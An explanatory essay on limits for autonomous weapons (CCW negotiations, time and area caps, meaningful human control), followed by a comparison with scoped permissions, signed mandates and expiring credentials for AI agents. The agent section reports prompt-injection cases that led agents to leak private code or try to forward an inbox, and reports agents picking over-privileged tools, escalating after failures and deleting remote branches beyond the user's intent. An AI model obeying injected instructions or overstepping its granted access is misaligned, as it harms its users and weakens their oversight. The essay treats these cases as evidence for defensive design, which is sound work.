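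The two camps disagree more about who should turn the general duties into specific limits than about the duties themselves. The ICRC itself says that a rigorous national legal review should already produce many of the limits it wants. But states interpret the same law differently, and a state that reads it loosely gains a military advantage over one that reads it strictly. A shared rule would reduce that advantage if the state with the loose reading joined.

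The American and Russian position is strongest on the limits that go beyond existing law. Existing law allows an army to attack a bus while it is carrying enemy troops. A rule that restricted autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would forbid them to attack the bus even then. The ICRC acknowledges this and argues that the added protection is worth the restriction.

### The November 2026 conference

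The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority backed a proposal early in the week to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states on the treaty side. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is a little stronger than Jurist's description of the same count, which includes states only "open to" negotiating one.

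The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. On Friday the majority offered a "framework protocol", then a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the proposed text on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

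The change of verb probably matters less than the headlines suggested. In 2019 the UN General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted a binding treaty five years later. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, while the CCW's experts have a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to write "an instrument". States will decide only after it is drafted whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and Russia and the United States can each veto a binding protocol then.

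The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Even if the experts finish a protocol in 2028 and every state accepts it, governments will still have to ratify it. The 1996 mine protocol took two and a half years to come into force. At that pace, a new protocol would not bind any state before about 2031.

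The convention also allows a majority of its parties to call a conference on a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported in August that 66 parties, one more than a majority, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. But some of those parties might not want to force a conference over American and Russian objections, and by custom the conference would also seek consensus. Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of the mine ban did in 1997. Such a treaty would probably come sooner and contain stricter limits, but it would not bind countries that did not join.

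### What a number can do

None of the proposed texts sets a maximum number of hours or square kilometers. A numerical limit would make some violations easy to establish. For example, if a treaty allowed a munition to operate for two hours and it attacked in the third hour, there would be no need to argue about the commander's judgment.

The difficulty is that the same figure permits very different risks. Suppose civilian vehicles travel at speed *v* in random directions, with an average of *ρ* vehicles per square kilometer. A square box with sides of length *L* contains *ρL*² vehicles at the start, and about 4*ρvLT*/π more enter during time *T*. With a box of 1 square kilometer, a period of one hour and a speed of 40 kilometers per hour, the total is about 52*ρ*. The densities below are invented:

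| Place | Moving vehicles per square kilometer | Vehicles in the box during the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Farmland | 0.1 | 5 |
| Town | 20 | About 1,000 |

A limit of one hour and one square kilometer therefore allows 20,000 times as much exposure in the town as in the desert. Nearly all the vehicles arrive after the hour begins, so for a small box, a treaty that limited area but not time would leave most of the risk unaddressed. These are counts of vehicles a weapon might encounter. A seeker that responds only to radar signals would ignore almost all of them, while one that looks for trucks might attack several.

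Negotiators could limit the exposure instead. A rule allowing an average of one civilian vehicle in the box would let a commander keep a weapon active for almost 20 hours in the desert, about 11 minutes in the farmland, and not at all in the town. But the rule would depend on an estimate of the traffic, and a commander who wants a longer attack has a reason to estimate low. Outsiders would find a false estimate much harder to detect than an attack in the third hour.

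Inspectors can test a sample of mines, and an army can't easily change the battery in a mine it has already scattered. But an army may need only minutes to rewrite a time limit in a drone's software. A treaty could also require a physical limit, such as a battery that lasts an hour, though armies would resist because they want drones that can fly long reconnaissance missions.

A commander might also mistake a numerical time limit for permission, and assume that an attack kept under a two-hour limit is lawful even in a crowded town. The ICRC's limits would add to the existing duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, so a short attack could still be illegal.

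The 1996 protocol varies its rules by place. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines don't need to expire if they are in a marked and monitored area with a fence or other barrier that keeps civilians out. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise set a longer time limit for the open sea than for land, and a very short one near towns. On land, though, no fence keeps civilians away from a moving weapon, and refugees can fill an empty road within minutes.

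## Is judgment before launch enough?

Under all the limits in the treaty drafts, a person could still approve an attack before anyone knows exactly what the weapon will hit. Supporters of a treaty often ask for meaningful human control, a disputed standard for how much people must understand and influence an attack. The U.S. government has consistently opposed that phrase and prefers "human judgment." Horowitz explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that "control" implies more supervision than many guided weapons get today, let alone unguided ones.

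### The case for deciding in advance

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the autonomy directive in 2023, imagines a missile with an AI seeker fired at enemy aircraft amid heavy jamming. A commander has authorized force and an operator launches the missile. It then looks for a target, and nobody can overrule its selection. Horowitz argues that the commander and operator have supplied the necessary judgment, as they do with today's AIM-120 air-to-air missile.

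The comparison is a little generous, because a pilot normally fires an AIM-120 at an aircraft that somebody has already detected, while the imagined missile would find its own target. Horowitz also accepts that an autonomous tank would probably need a lot of human oversight, because it could meet many kinds of targets and situations. The argument therefore works best in what Horowitz calls "cleaner" surroundings, such as the sky over a war zone.

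In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a U.S. Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) treats planning itself as the judgment, and would count it as enough if a trained and certified staff completes the normal planning for a lawful attack. The staff would fill in a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, how long the weapon may go without human contact, and why the situation calls for such a weapon. The radar order already contains most of this information. Deveraux would let division or joint task force commanders release weapons that fly deep into enemy territory, and brigade or even battalion commanders release less controversial ones.

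He also points out that armies have long made such choices with mines, since a person picks the trigger and the site and then leaves. But this precedent weakens his case as much as it supports it, because most governments banned anti-personnel mines after seeing what those choices did to civilians.

A better argument is that commanders who decide early have time to think. In 2003 the operator of the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a U.S. advocacy group. The commander at 22:00 could have spent the evening studying the map, asking a lawyer about the hospital and writing down the reasons. Investigators will also have a signed order with coordinates if the attack goes wrong.

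Some experimental evidence suggests that a few seconds are not enough to understand a scene. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2017 laboratory study of automated driving, in which 34 people watched animated traffic scenes and then reconstructed where the cars had been. Their layouts improved with viewing time up to roughly 7 to 12 seconds, and their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants were not officers, and remembering traffic is easier than judging whether an attack is proportionate. Still, an operator with five seconds of live video may understand the scene less well than a planner who has an hour to study an old photograph.

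Michael Schmitt, then at the U.S. Naval War College, made the legal case in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). The paper responds to Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that they could not meet the law's tests. Schmitt argued that the report had confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones. For example, shooting a civilian with a rifle is illegal even though the rifle is a lawful weapon. Likewise, a commander breaks the law by launching an autonomous weapon into a place where it will probably cause excessive harm, even though software chooses the target.

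Human Rights Watch had argued that proportionality requires more than "a balancing of quantitative data." Schmitt thought a person could do much of the balancing beforehand by setting a limit on the civilian harm acceptable in destroying one tank. The limit would have to be very conservative, but the software could raise it if it found a concentration of tanks, which would be a more valuable target. The law requires commanders to be reasonable, not perfect. If a commander reasonably expects five civilian deaths and fifteen people die, the attack was lawful as long as five deaths would not have been excessive.

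### The case against

At 22:00, the commander approves a category of target without knowing which radar the munition will attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who made a similar point about the Zaporizhzhia strike, argues that this breaks the link that international criminal law requires between intent and a specific attack. A commander is therefore unlikely to face prosecution if the weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching. Jamming also hides the evidence, because nobody can check afterward what the drone detected.

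Deveraux concedes much of this. He expects many strikes in a coordinated attack to go unobserved. He also wants a reporting system like the one for aviation accidents, but such a system would miss any accident that went unnoticed. In one of his examples, munitions monitor an enemy supply route and may attack any group of three or more vehicles. Three buses carrying evacuees would also meet that criterion. A reconnaissance drone might find the wrecks the next day without establishing why the munitions attacked them.

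A soldier who is a lawful target can be wounded or try to surrender within seconds, so their legal status can change faster than a commander can change an order. The ICRC notes that governments disagree about what a white flag means, because some treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. A commander can't write a reliable rule for a gesture whose meaning depends so much on context.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the main reason for giving a weapon autonomy is also the main reason against it, because a weapon most needs to act alone when its link is down and nobody can correct it. Machine-learning software can give wrong answers with high confidence in unfamiliar surroundings. The Pentagon's Maven image-analysis system had been trained mainly on Middle Eastern imagery, and it did poorly when analysts used it to follow refugees in Ukraine in 2022. People noticed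 the problem and added Ukrainian images, which they could not do for a munition already in flight.

The group wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defenses. The radar order would need a waiver, because no person would be in contact with the munition to make that decision.

Long use doesn't prove that a practice is acceptable, because each deployment makes the next one look normal. Bode and Watts (2023) argue that loitering munitions have set problematic precedents for human control, and in March 2026 the ICRC (2026) warned that armed forces were loosening their limits on where they use autonomous weapons and against what targets.

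The Patriot's second friendly-fire accident in 2003 shows that even a clear order does not prove that anyone decided to attack. After the first accident killed a Tornado's crew, the U.S. Army told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate extra step. Less than two weeks later, an officer who had not decided to attack anything ordered launchers to "ready" as a preparation, not knowing or not remembering that this would set off an automatic engagement. A Patriot battery then shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

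### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers in the Netherlands, offered a middle position in 2018. They started from "guidance control," an idea from the philosophy of free will. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, summarizes it as the ability to reason about an action beforehand, to change course for ethical reasons, and to reach the decision through one's own thinking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for meaningful human control of a machine:

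- **Tracking:** the machine's behavior responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the machine can do, and understands why others could rightly hold that person responsible for the result.

A munition could meet both conditions without a live link. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" had a working link but failed the tracing condition.

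Tracing is meant to prevent a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no one can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn. With an autonomous weapon, the commander may not have been able to predict the attack, the programmer did not order it, and punishing the weapon makes no sense. In a survey experiment that James Igoe Walsh published in 2015, people still held political and military leaders responsible when such weapons were involved, and also blamed designers and programmers. The public may therefore spread blame rather than withhold it, but that doesn't make the blame fair or give a prosecutor proof of intent.

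Part of the gap closes if responsibility covers the whole series of launches. Suppose each launch carries a 1 percent chance of killing civilians in a way that careful staff could not have predicted. Over 100 launches, the chance of at least one such accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The commander of the launch that kills them may have done nothing wrong. But whoever approved all 100 could foresee that civilians would probably die, and should answer for that choice.

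### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an advance control directive, modeled on the advance care directives in which patients record which treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide. The control directive would record what an autonomous system may do while nobody can reach it. It would describe the system's abilities and weaknesses, the expected terrain and weather, the permitted missions, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for each function.

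The commander would prepare by spending many hours in simulations that slow down fast events and speed up slow ones to a pace people can follow. For the radar order, the staff could run the two-hour search in five minutes and repeat it with different traffic and radar positions. Devitt insists that the commander get all the relevant facts. Misleading information can invalidate a patient's directive, and by the same logic a commander given only some of the facts has not really made the decision.

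Devitt also reports the evidence against the model. Many studies have found that medical directives don't improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and no conversation covers every possibility. Devitt thinks machines may be easier to plan for, since engineers can restrict what they do, and notes that a machine can't change its mind about the agreement.

The comparison has two other problems. A doctor or relative can interpret a patient's directive at the bedside, but the munition has no one to interpret its orders. Patients also accept risks to their own bodies, while the commander accepts them on behalf of strangers. A commander's directive is therefore better as a discipline for planners, and as evidence for a later inquiry, than as a form of consent. Even that evidence may be incomplete, because Devitt wants the system to transmit its log when the link returns,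 but a loitering munition that hits its target destroys its log unless it can transmit it first.

### A change of facts at 02:30

Suppose the staff in the radar order has good evidence that everyone has left the 20-kilometer box, and the commander knows that the munition's seeker can't detect people. At 02:40 the munition finds a radar in an empty field and destroys it. The order satisfies tracing because a commander who understood the weapon signed it. The munition also responded to the signal, the place and the time, which turned out to be the only facts that mattered.

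Now suppose refugees drive into the box at 02:30 and stop beside the radar. The commander would call off the attack if anyone could reach the munition, but no one can. It attacks anyway, so tracking fails. The commander's responsibility depends on what the staff could have expected. If fighting had begun that evening in a nearby town, and the only road out crossed the box, the staff could have predicted the refugees' arrival and the commander is to blame. If the refugees were fleeing a dam that burst at midnight, most people would be more forgiving.

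The munition could not detect people in the first version either. Tracking depends on how a weapon would respond if the facts were different, so on a strict reading the first attack also lacked meaningful human control, even though it turned out well. On a looser reading, planners may ignore very unlikely changes, so clearing an area or choosing a desert can make a simple weapon acceptable.

The looser reading is more sensible, because the strict one would condemn nearly every weapon. A rifle bullet can't avoid a child who runs into its path. Devitt notes that for most of history people have regarded such deaths as terrible but not immoral, if the shooter did their best with what they knew. But a bullet flies for about a second, while the radar munition may be out of contact for almost six hours. In that time, many changes are likely enough that the commander has to plan for them.

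A directive might have helped if the simulations had led someone to ask where people would flee. The staff could then have banned attacks within 500 meters of the road. If the road runs straight across the box, the ban removes 20 square kilometers, or 5 percent of the area. But it might remove far more than 5 percent of the targets, because truck-mounted radars tend to stay near roads. It also would not protect refugees who had left the road to hide.

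### How many attacks?

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions mostly apply to each "attack," which Additional Protocol I defines as an act of violence against the adversary. That definition does not settle where one attack ends and the next begins. The Asser Institute, a Dutch center for international law, gives an example from the researcher Kwik. At 12:00 a commander activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At 15:00 the commander activates it again, and it fires six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes. This could count as thirteen attacks (one per shot), eight (one per tank), two (one per activation) or a single long attack. Lawyers have no consensus, and Kwik proposes a method for deciding how much autonomous activity can count as a single attack.

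The ICRC would count each engagement of a particular target as a separate attack, so there would probably be eight attacks. It also dates every attack from activation, which in the radar order is 22:00, even though the munition may not strike until 02:00. If the link were reliable enough for an operator to send an arming signal at 02:00, the attack would begin then, and the commander would have to judge it using information four hours newer.

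Whether a strike is lawful can depend on whether it counts as a separate attack or as part of a larger one. Suppose a commander sends eight munitions into the box. The staff expects seven to hit valuable radars in open country and one to hit an old training radar beside an apartment block, killing six people. If the eight strikes are one attack, the commander weighs eight radars against six deaths. Judged alone, the strike on the training radar kills six people to destroy a target of little value, which looks excessive. The ICRC's allowance for strikes within a larger assault applies only if the assault has defined limits and the strikes serve a shared objective, so a commander couldn't justify that strike just by putting it in the same order as the others.

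### Verifying and cancelling without a link

In the duty to verify targets, "feasible" means practically possible given both humanitarian and military considerations. Schmitt reads this fairly strictly. If a reconnaissance drone could measurably improve identification, and sending it is feasible, the commander must not rely on the autonomous weapon alone. The commander need not send the drone if the risk to it outweighs the gain, or if it could save more civilians elsewhere.

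Verification also affects the time of launch. If the box is 150 kilometers away and the munition flies at 185 kilometers per hour, the flight takes about 49 minutes. The crew could launch at about 01:10 instead of 22:00 and still arrive by 02:00, giving the staff three more hours to watch the roads. Unless there is a military reason to launch at 22:00, such as a gap in the enemy's defenses, doing so is hard to justify.

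The duty to cancel is harder to apply. It makes more sense to count the loss of control against a weapon when choosing it than to argue that the duty lapses once the link fails because the law doesn't demand the impossible. If the duty lapsed, a commander could escape it by choosing a weapon that nobody can recall. Schmitt and the ICRC are closer on this point than their reputations suggest. Schmitt says the law forbids an autonomous weapon if one under human control would probably do less harm, be as likely to succeed and pose no significant risk to its operator.

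Some duties also remain after the link fails. If headquarters learns of the refugees at 02:35, it should keep trying other frequencies, hold back any munitions still on the ground, and consider broadcasting a warning, even though the radar crew would hear it too.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Several of these disputes are about facts. Researchers could measure how often civilians enter a box after launch, or how often seekers choose the wrong object under jamming. They could also give officers the same mission, allow some ten minutes to plan and others three hours, and compare the limits the officers set. Whether courts will convict commanders is also partly a factual question, and the first trials would provide evidence.

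Schmitt's conclusion depends heavily on facts that he did not have in 2013. If evidence showed that autonomous munitions killed half as many civilians as weapons under human control, for the same military result, he would say that a ban leads to more civilian deaths. If they killed twice as many, his reading of the law would prohibit them wherever a safer weapon was available.

Other objections are moral claims about what people owe one another in war, and they would remain even if the result were favorable. Some people may believe that a person should decide on each killing, or that a victim's family should be told who was responsible and why. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants binding duties for states and liability for the companies that build the weapons. Fewer deaths would not by themselves make anyone answerable for the deaths that still occurred.

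The acceptable level of risk involves both kinds of question. A staff can estimate a 2 percent chance of refugees reaching the radar before 04:00, but the estimate can't establish whether the commander may impose that risk on them to destroy one radar.

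## AI agents with scoped permissions, budgets and expiring credentials

A company that lets an AI agent buy spare parts overnight also has to decide beforehand what to allow, although the agent's mistakes usually lose money rather than kill people. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal, choosing and operating other software such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment service. The agent would save little time if a person had to approve every step, so the person can instead give it a scoped permission, which allows only named actions on named resources.

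### Limits outside the model

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize the open issues of one project on GitHub, a website where programmers store code. The agent needs only two read-only tools for that one project. But if the user signs in with an older type of access token, the agent gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can change things, and can use them on every project the user can access. The paper cites a report that hidden instructions in a public project led an agent to publish its user's private code, a type of attack called prompt injection.

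A token limited to reading that one project would have prevented the leak. But the user's next task might be to fix a bug, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve a different project. So every grant is either broader than the current task needs or too narrow for the next one.

Instructions alone do not dependably limit an AI agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of buying a flight. A user could put a card number and a budget in the agent's instructions, but the spending limit would then depend on the model following them and on nobody tricking it. It is safer for the booking service to store the card and enforce the limit itself.

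South and colleagues propose a scheme that would let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent represents and what that person has allowed it to do. The scheme extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets an app read a person's calendar without knowing their password, and OpenID Connect, which handles sign-ins. The agent would carry a signed credential that also lists the agent's limitations. In one example, a doctor's text-only agent logs in to a medical portal and receives a video assessment that it can't process. The doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it didn't use all the information. If the credential had listed the limitation, the portal could have asked for a human review.

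A separate program can also check everything the agent tries to do. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary on the messaging service Slack, so the agent needs permission to read emails and post messages. A language model drafts the wider rules, but they take effect only after approval. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the rules automatically narrow to allow Slack messages only to that name. One of the emails contains hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The program blocks the attempt because no rule lets the agent send email.

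A language model can propose any change to the rules, but ordinary logic software checks whether the new rules allow something the old ones didn't. In one set of simulated tasks, only 6% of the changes needed approval. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% in that set and from 70.3% to 3.9% in another, and the agents remained about as useful. The protection still depends on whoever approves the wider rules, because the checking program will allow an attack if a person approves a change that the attacker planted.

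### Permissions that can only narrow

Programmers worked on this kind of delegation long before AI agents. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a credential that any holder can restrict further but nobody can loosen.

A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions and a signature. The service that issues it keeps a secret key *K* and calculates signatures with a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short code. Anyone who has the key can calculate the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key. Each signature becomes the key for the next one:

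- *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)
- *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "only suppliers A, B and C")
- *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "only supplier B")

Suppose a company's main agent holds the macaroon with signature *s*₁. It can calculate *s*₂ without contacting the service, then pass the narrower macaroon to a helper agent. The helper can't remove the last condition, because that would require *s*₁, which it never received. Adding a condition that allows "any supplier" doesn't help, because every condition has to be true. The service has *K*, so it recalculates the chain, compares the result with the signature and checks each condition. An army, by contrast, relies only on discipline to stop a colonel from passing on wider authority than a general gave.

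Anyone who copies a macaroon can use it, unless one of its conditions ties it to a particular user or device. The conditions also apply to each request separately. A condition of "no more than $200" would block an order for $201 but allow five orders of $190, because the macaroon contains no running total. To limit total spending, the service has to track it.

### Buying printer parts for up to $200

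Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a common way for an agent to prove to shops and payment companies that its user authorized a purchase. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in, is now turning it into a formal standard. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, users in "Human Present" mode approve the final basket. In "Human Not Present" mode, they sign a set of limits, called an open mandate, and the agent later signs a closed mandate for a particular purchase within those limits while the user is away.

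Suppose an office manager allows an agent to buy printer parts from three suppliers for up to $200 within 24 hours. The agent drafts the limits, a program with no language model displays them, and the manager signs them with a fingerprint. The signed mandates name the agent's digital key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without that key.

At 09:00 the next morning, the agent finds a suitable part for $140 at supplier B. The supplier signs the basket and price, and the agent signs closed mandates for exactly that basket. The payment provider checks the amount and the payee and releases a payment token. The supplier checks the items and completes the sale. The agent gets signed receipts, which serve as a log if anyone disputes the purchase.

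| Limit | Radar order | Printer parts | Who checks the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | A square 20 kilometers on a side | Three named suppliers | The supplier and the payment provider |
| Target class | Air-defense radars | A list of products | The supplier |
| Number of attacks | One, because there is one munition | $200 in total, with an optional limit on the number of payments | The payment provider |
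| Time window | 02:00 to 04:00 | 24 hours from signing | The supplier and the payment provider |

Somebody again has to write the list that defines the target class. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* contains no category for printer parts, so the manager has to approve individual products. The supplier's software will refuse an unlisted part that would have worked and accept a listed part that doesn't fit the printer. A dishonest supplier could ignore the list because the payment provider checks the money but not the items. The signed records would still help the manager win a dispute.

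The current version also limits each list of products to one order. If the agent needs parts from two suppliers, the manager probably has to sign two sets of mandates and divide the $200 between them in advance. For repeat payments under one mandate, such as for a monthly toner delivery, AP2's *Payment Mandate* rules let the user limit their frequency and number.

The total is the hardest limit to get right. Dakota, a payments company, warns developers that without an overall ceiling, each payee has a separate budget. If the manager's $200 applied to each of the three suppliers, the agent could spend $600. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before a customer can add a payee to an agent's list. Inconsistent units can also cause errors. AP2's documentation defines the maximum for a single payment in cents but shows the total budget in what look like dollars. A programmer who entered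 20000 for both would limit each payment to $200, but the limit on the total would be $20,000 if the checking program read that figure as dollars.

An agent can also overspend when orders arrive at the same time. Suppose two $150 orders arrive together while the full $200 is available. If the payment provider checks both before recording either, it approves both and the agent spends $300. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving the money before issuing a credential that works only once. The first order would reserve $150, and the second would fail because only $50 remained. Munitions that have lost contact can't share a limit this way.

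### When nobody can check for revocation

If the manager learns that someone has stolen the agent's credential, the manager can revoke it, but this helps only if the services that accept the credential can find out. Birgisson and colleagues list three methods that depend on current information: the service can check a list of revoked credentials, demand recent proof that the credential is still good, or require the holder to collect a missing piece of it. Their fourth method is to make credentials that last a very short time. These stop working at a set time even if nobody can send a message, as self-destructing mines are supposed to do.

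If a credential lasts for time *L* and a thief copies it at age *a*, a service that can't check for revocation may go on accepting it for *L* − *a*. For a theft 10 minutes after issue:

| Life of the credential | Longest possible misuse | Renewals needed in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 23 hours 50 minutes | 0 |
| 1 hour | 50 minutes | 23 |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 95 |

These figures assume that the thief has only the credential. An attacker who controls the agent can keep renewing the credential until somebody tells the issuer to stop. If the manager notices after two hours and the credentials last 15 minutes, misuse could continue for up to two hours and 15 minutes. A spending cap limits the loss during that time only if the payment provider is still tracking the total spent.

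AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandates in its documentation last one hour. An agent with a very short-lived credential has to stop whenever it can't reach the issuer for a new one. A munition that needs a confirming message at 01:45 has the same weakness. Stopping is nearly always the right choice for the office, because a late printer part does little harm.

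Expiry also can't erase what an agent has learned, since the text of a private file it read may still be in its working memory. Parkinson and colleagues would therefore keep a record of what each session has accessed. They consider it dangerous to combine untrusted content, private data and the ability to send things out or change them. A session that has had any two could not get the third until the operator wiped the agent's memory, even if the agent had given up the earlier permissions.

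They would also charge the agent's limited budget for every minute it holds extra permissions. In their example, the rate is 1.5 times normal when the session has one of the three dangerous properties and 3 times normal when it has two. The agent would see these rates while planning, which should give it a reason to choose weaker tools and return permissions early. They have not tested the scheme and admit that a model has no natural reason to save its budget.

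### How people and agents use permissions

People who must approve each action separately stop paying attention, so this may not be safer than granting permission in advance. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a separate model that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

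Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it was making the automatic reviewer the default. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The fall from 17% to 5% is still good evidence of fatigue, since all the testers worked under the same conditions.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many who reject a plan probably want different code and aren't worried about danger. Still, the difference gives some support to the argument that people judge better beforehand than when they are repeatedly interrupted.

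Other users avoid the interruptions by allowing almost everything. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules to let commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

Part of the difficulty is that ordinary users now write security rules. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that no developer sets an agent's access policy in advance, so there is only a user who types a request and may know nothing about security. The paper quotes OpenAI's advice to users: "Enable only the connectors needed for the current task." The advice is sensible, but few people will change their settings before every task.

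Ready-made add-ons can also have more privileges than they need. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a task, and confirmed excessive privileges in 6,590 of them, or about 10%.

AI agents often choose more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three limited tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. Six models used a more powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. The rate ranged from about 65% for a small open model to under 10% for three other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Models released since then may do better.

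The researchers also made the limited tools fail temporarily, for example with connection errors. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool immediately in 5 cases, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The failures therefore led the agent to use broader authority, whereas Oktenli's rule is that a weapon should lose permissions when conditions get worse. A user who wants to prevent this has to withhold the powerful tools, because the agent can't be relied on to avoid them.

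Stricter permissions can stop an agent from finishing its work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, wrote 600 task descriptions for an imaginary company and labeled which of 15 permissions each task required. Limiting agents to their department's usual permissions removed 27.9% of the exposure, with riskier permissions counting for more. Adding a small model that predicted which permissions each task needed raised the reduction to 84.4%. But in a test on 100 of the tasks, the model denied at least one necessary permission for 21 of them.

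A larger commercial model made this mistake in 11 tasks, but it granted unnecessary permissions in 42, compared with 23 for the small model. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system ready for use should wrongly restrict fewer than 10% of tasks. No setting of either model met that standard. The 84.4% figure also makes the result look slightly better than it is, because it includes permissions that the agents needed and lost. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring false denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. By those measures, predicting permissions separately for every task is promising but not yet practical without a person to handle the exceptions.

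### How far the comparison with weapons goes

A payment provider can enforce a $200 limit by refusing a $201 order, even if an attacker has taken over the agent completely. The radar munition has no outside service to refuse its attacks, so its own computer has to enforce the box, the target class and the time window. A fault in that computer could make all three limits fail at once. Physical limits don't depend on the computer. A munition can't fly farther than its fuel allows, and a drone can't fly beyond the length of its cable, just as a person sent to the shop with $200 in cash can't overspend when the card network is down.

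A budget also limits how much harm a permission can do. If a company issued 1,000 permissions of $200 each and 1% went completely wrong, it would lose at most $2,000. A limit on the number of attacks doesn't limit harm in the same way, because a munition restricted to one attack might kill nobody or dozens of people, depending on where it strikes. Some software permissions are more like the munition, since a spending cap doesn't limit the damage if an agent publishes medical records or deletes the only copy of a database.

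The manager can usually return a wrong part, and a payment company can refund a charge, so a company can start with small limits, read the log each morning and adjust the limits. This is reasonable when mistakes are minor and reversible. A commander who did the same would be learning from deaths, and the munition might have destroyed its own log. If the limits wrongly block a part, the agent can ask the manager to approve it, but a munition without a link can't ask anyone. Armed forces therefore have more reason to set loose limits, even though their mistakes do the most harm.

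Software agents and weapons are most alike when a permitted action no longer serves its purpose. Suppose the company decides at 08:30 to scrap the printer, and nobody tells the agent. The $140 order at 09:00 passes every check because it is from an approved supplier, for a listed part, under $200 and within 24 hours. The munition that attacks a radar with refugees beside it also stays within its permitted area, target class and time window. AP2's designers accept that an attacker may trick an agent into a poor purchase, and rely on the limits to cap the loss.

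A checker that tries to judge purpose can help, but it has to interpret what the user meant. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (unused versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, though the user may have meant only local ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of its automatic checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

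The manager gave the original instructions before the company decided to scrap the printer, so even a perfect reading of them would not have stopped the $140 order. Someone who knew about that decision had half an hour to cancel the mandate or warn the payment provider, but the commander whose link has failed has no similar way to stop the munition.
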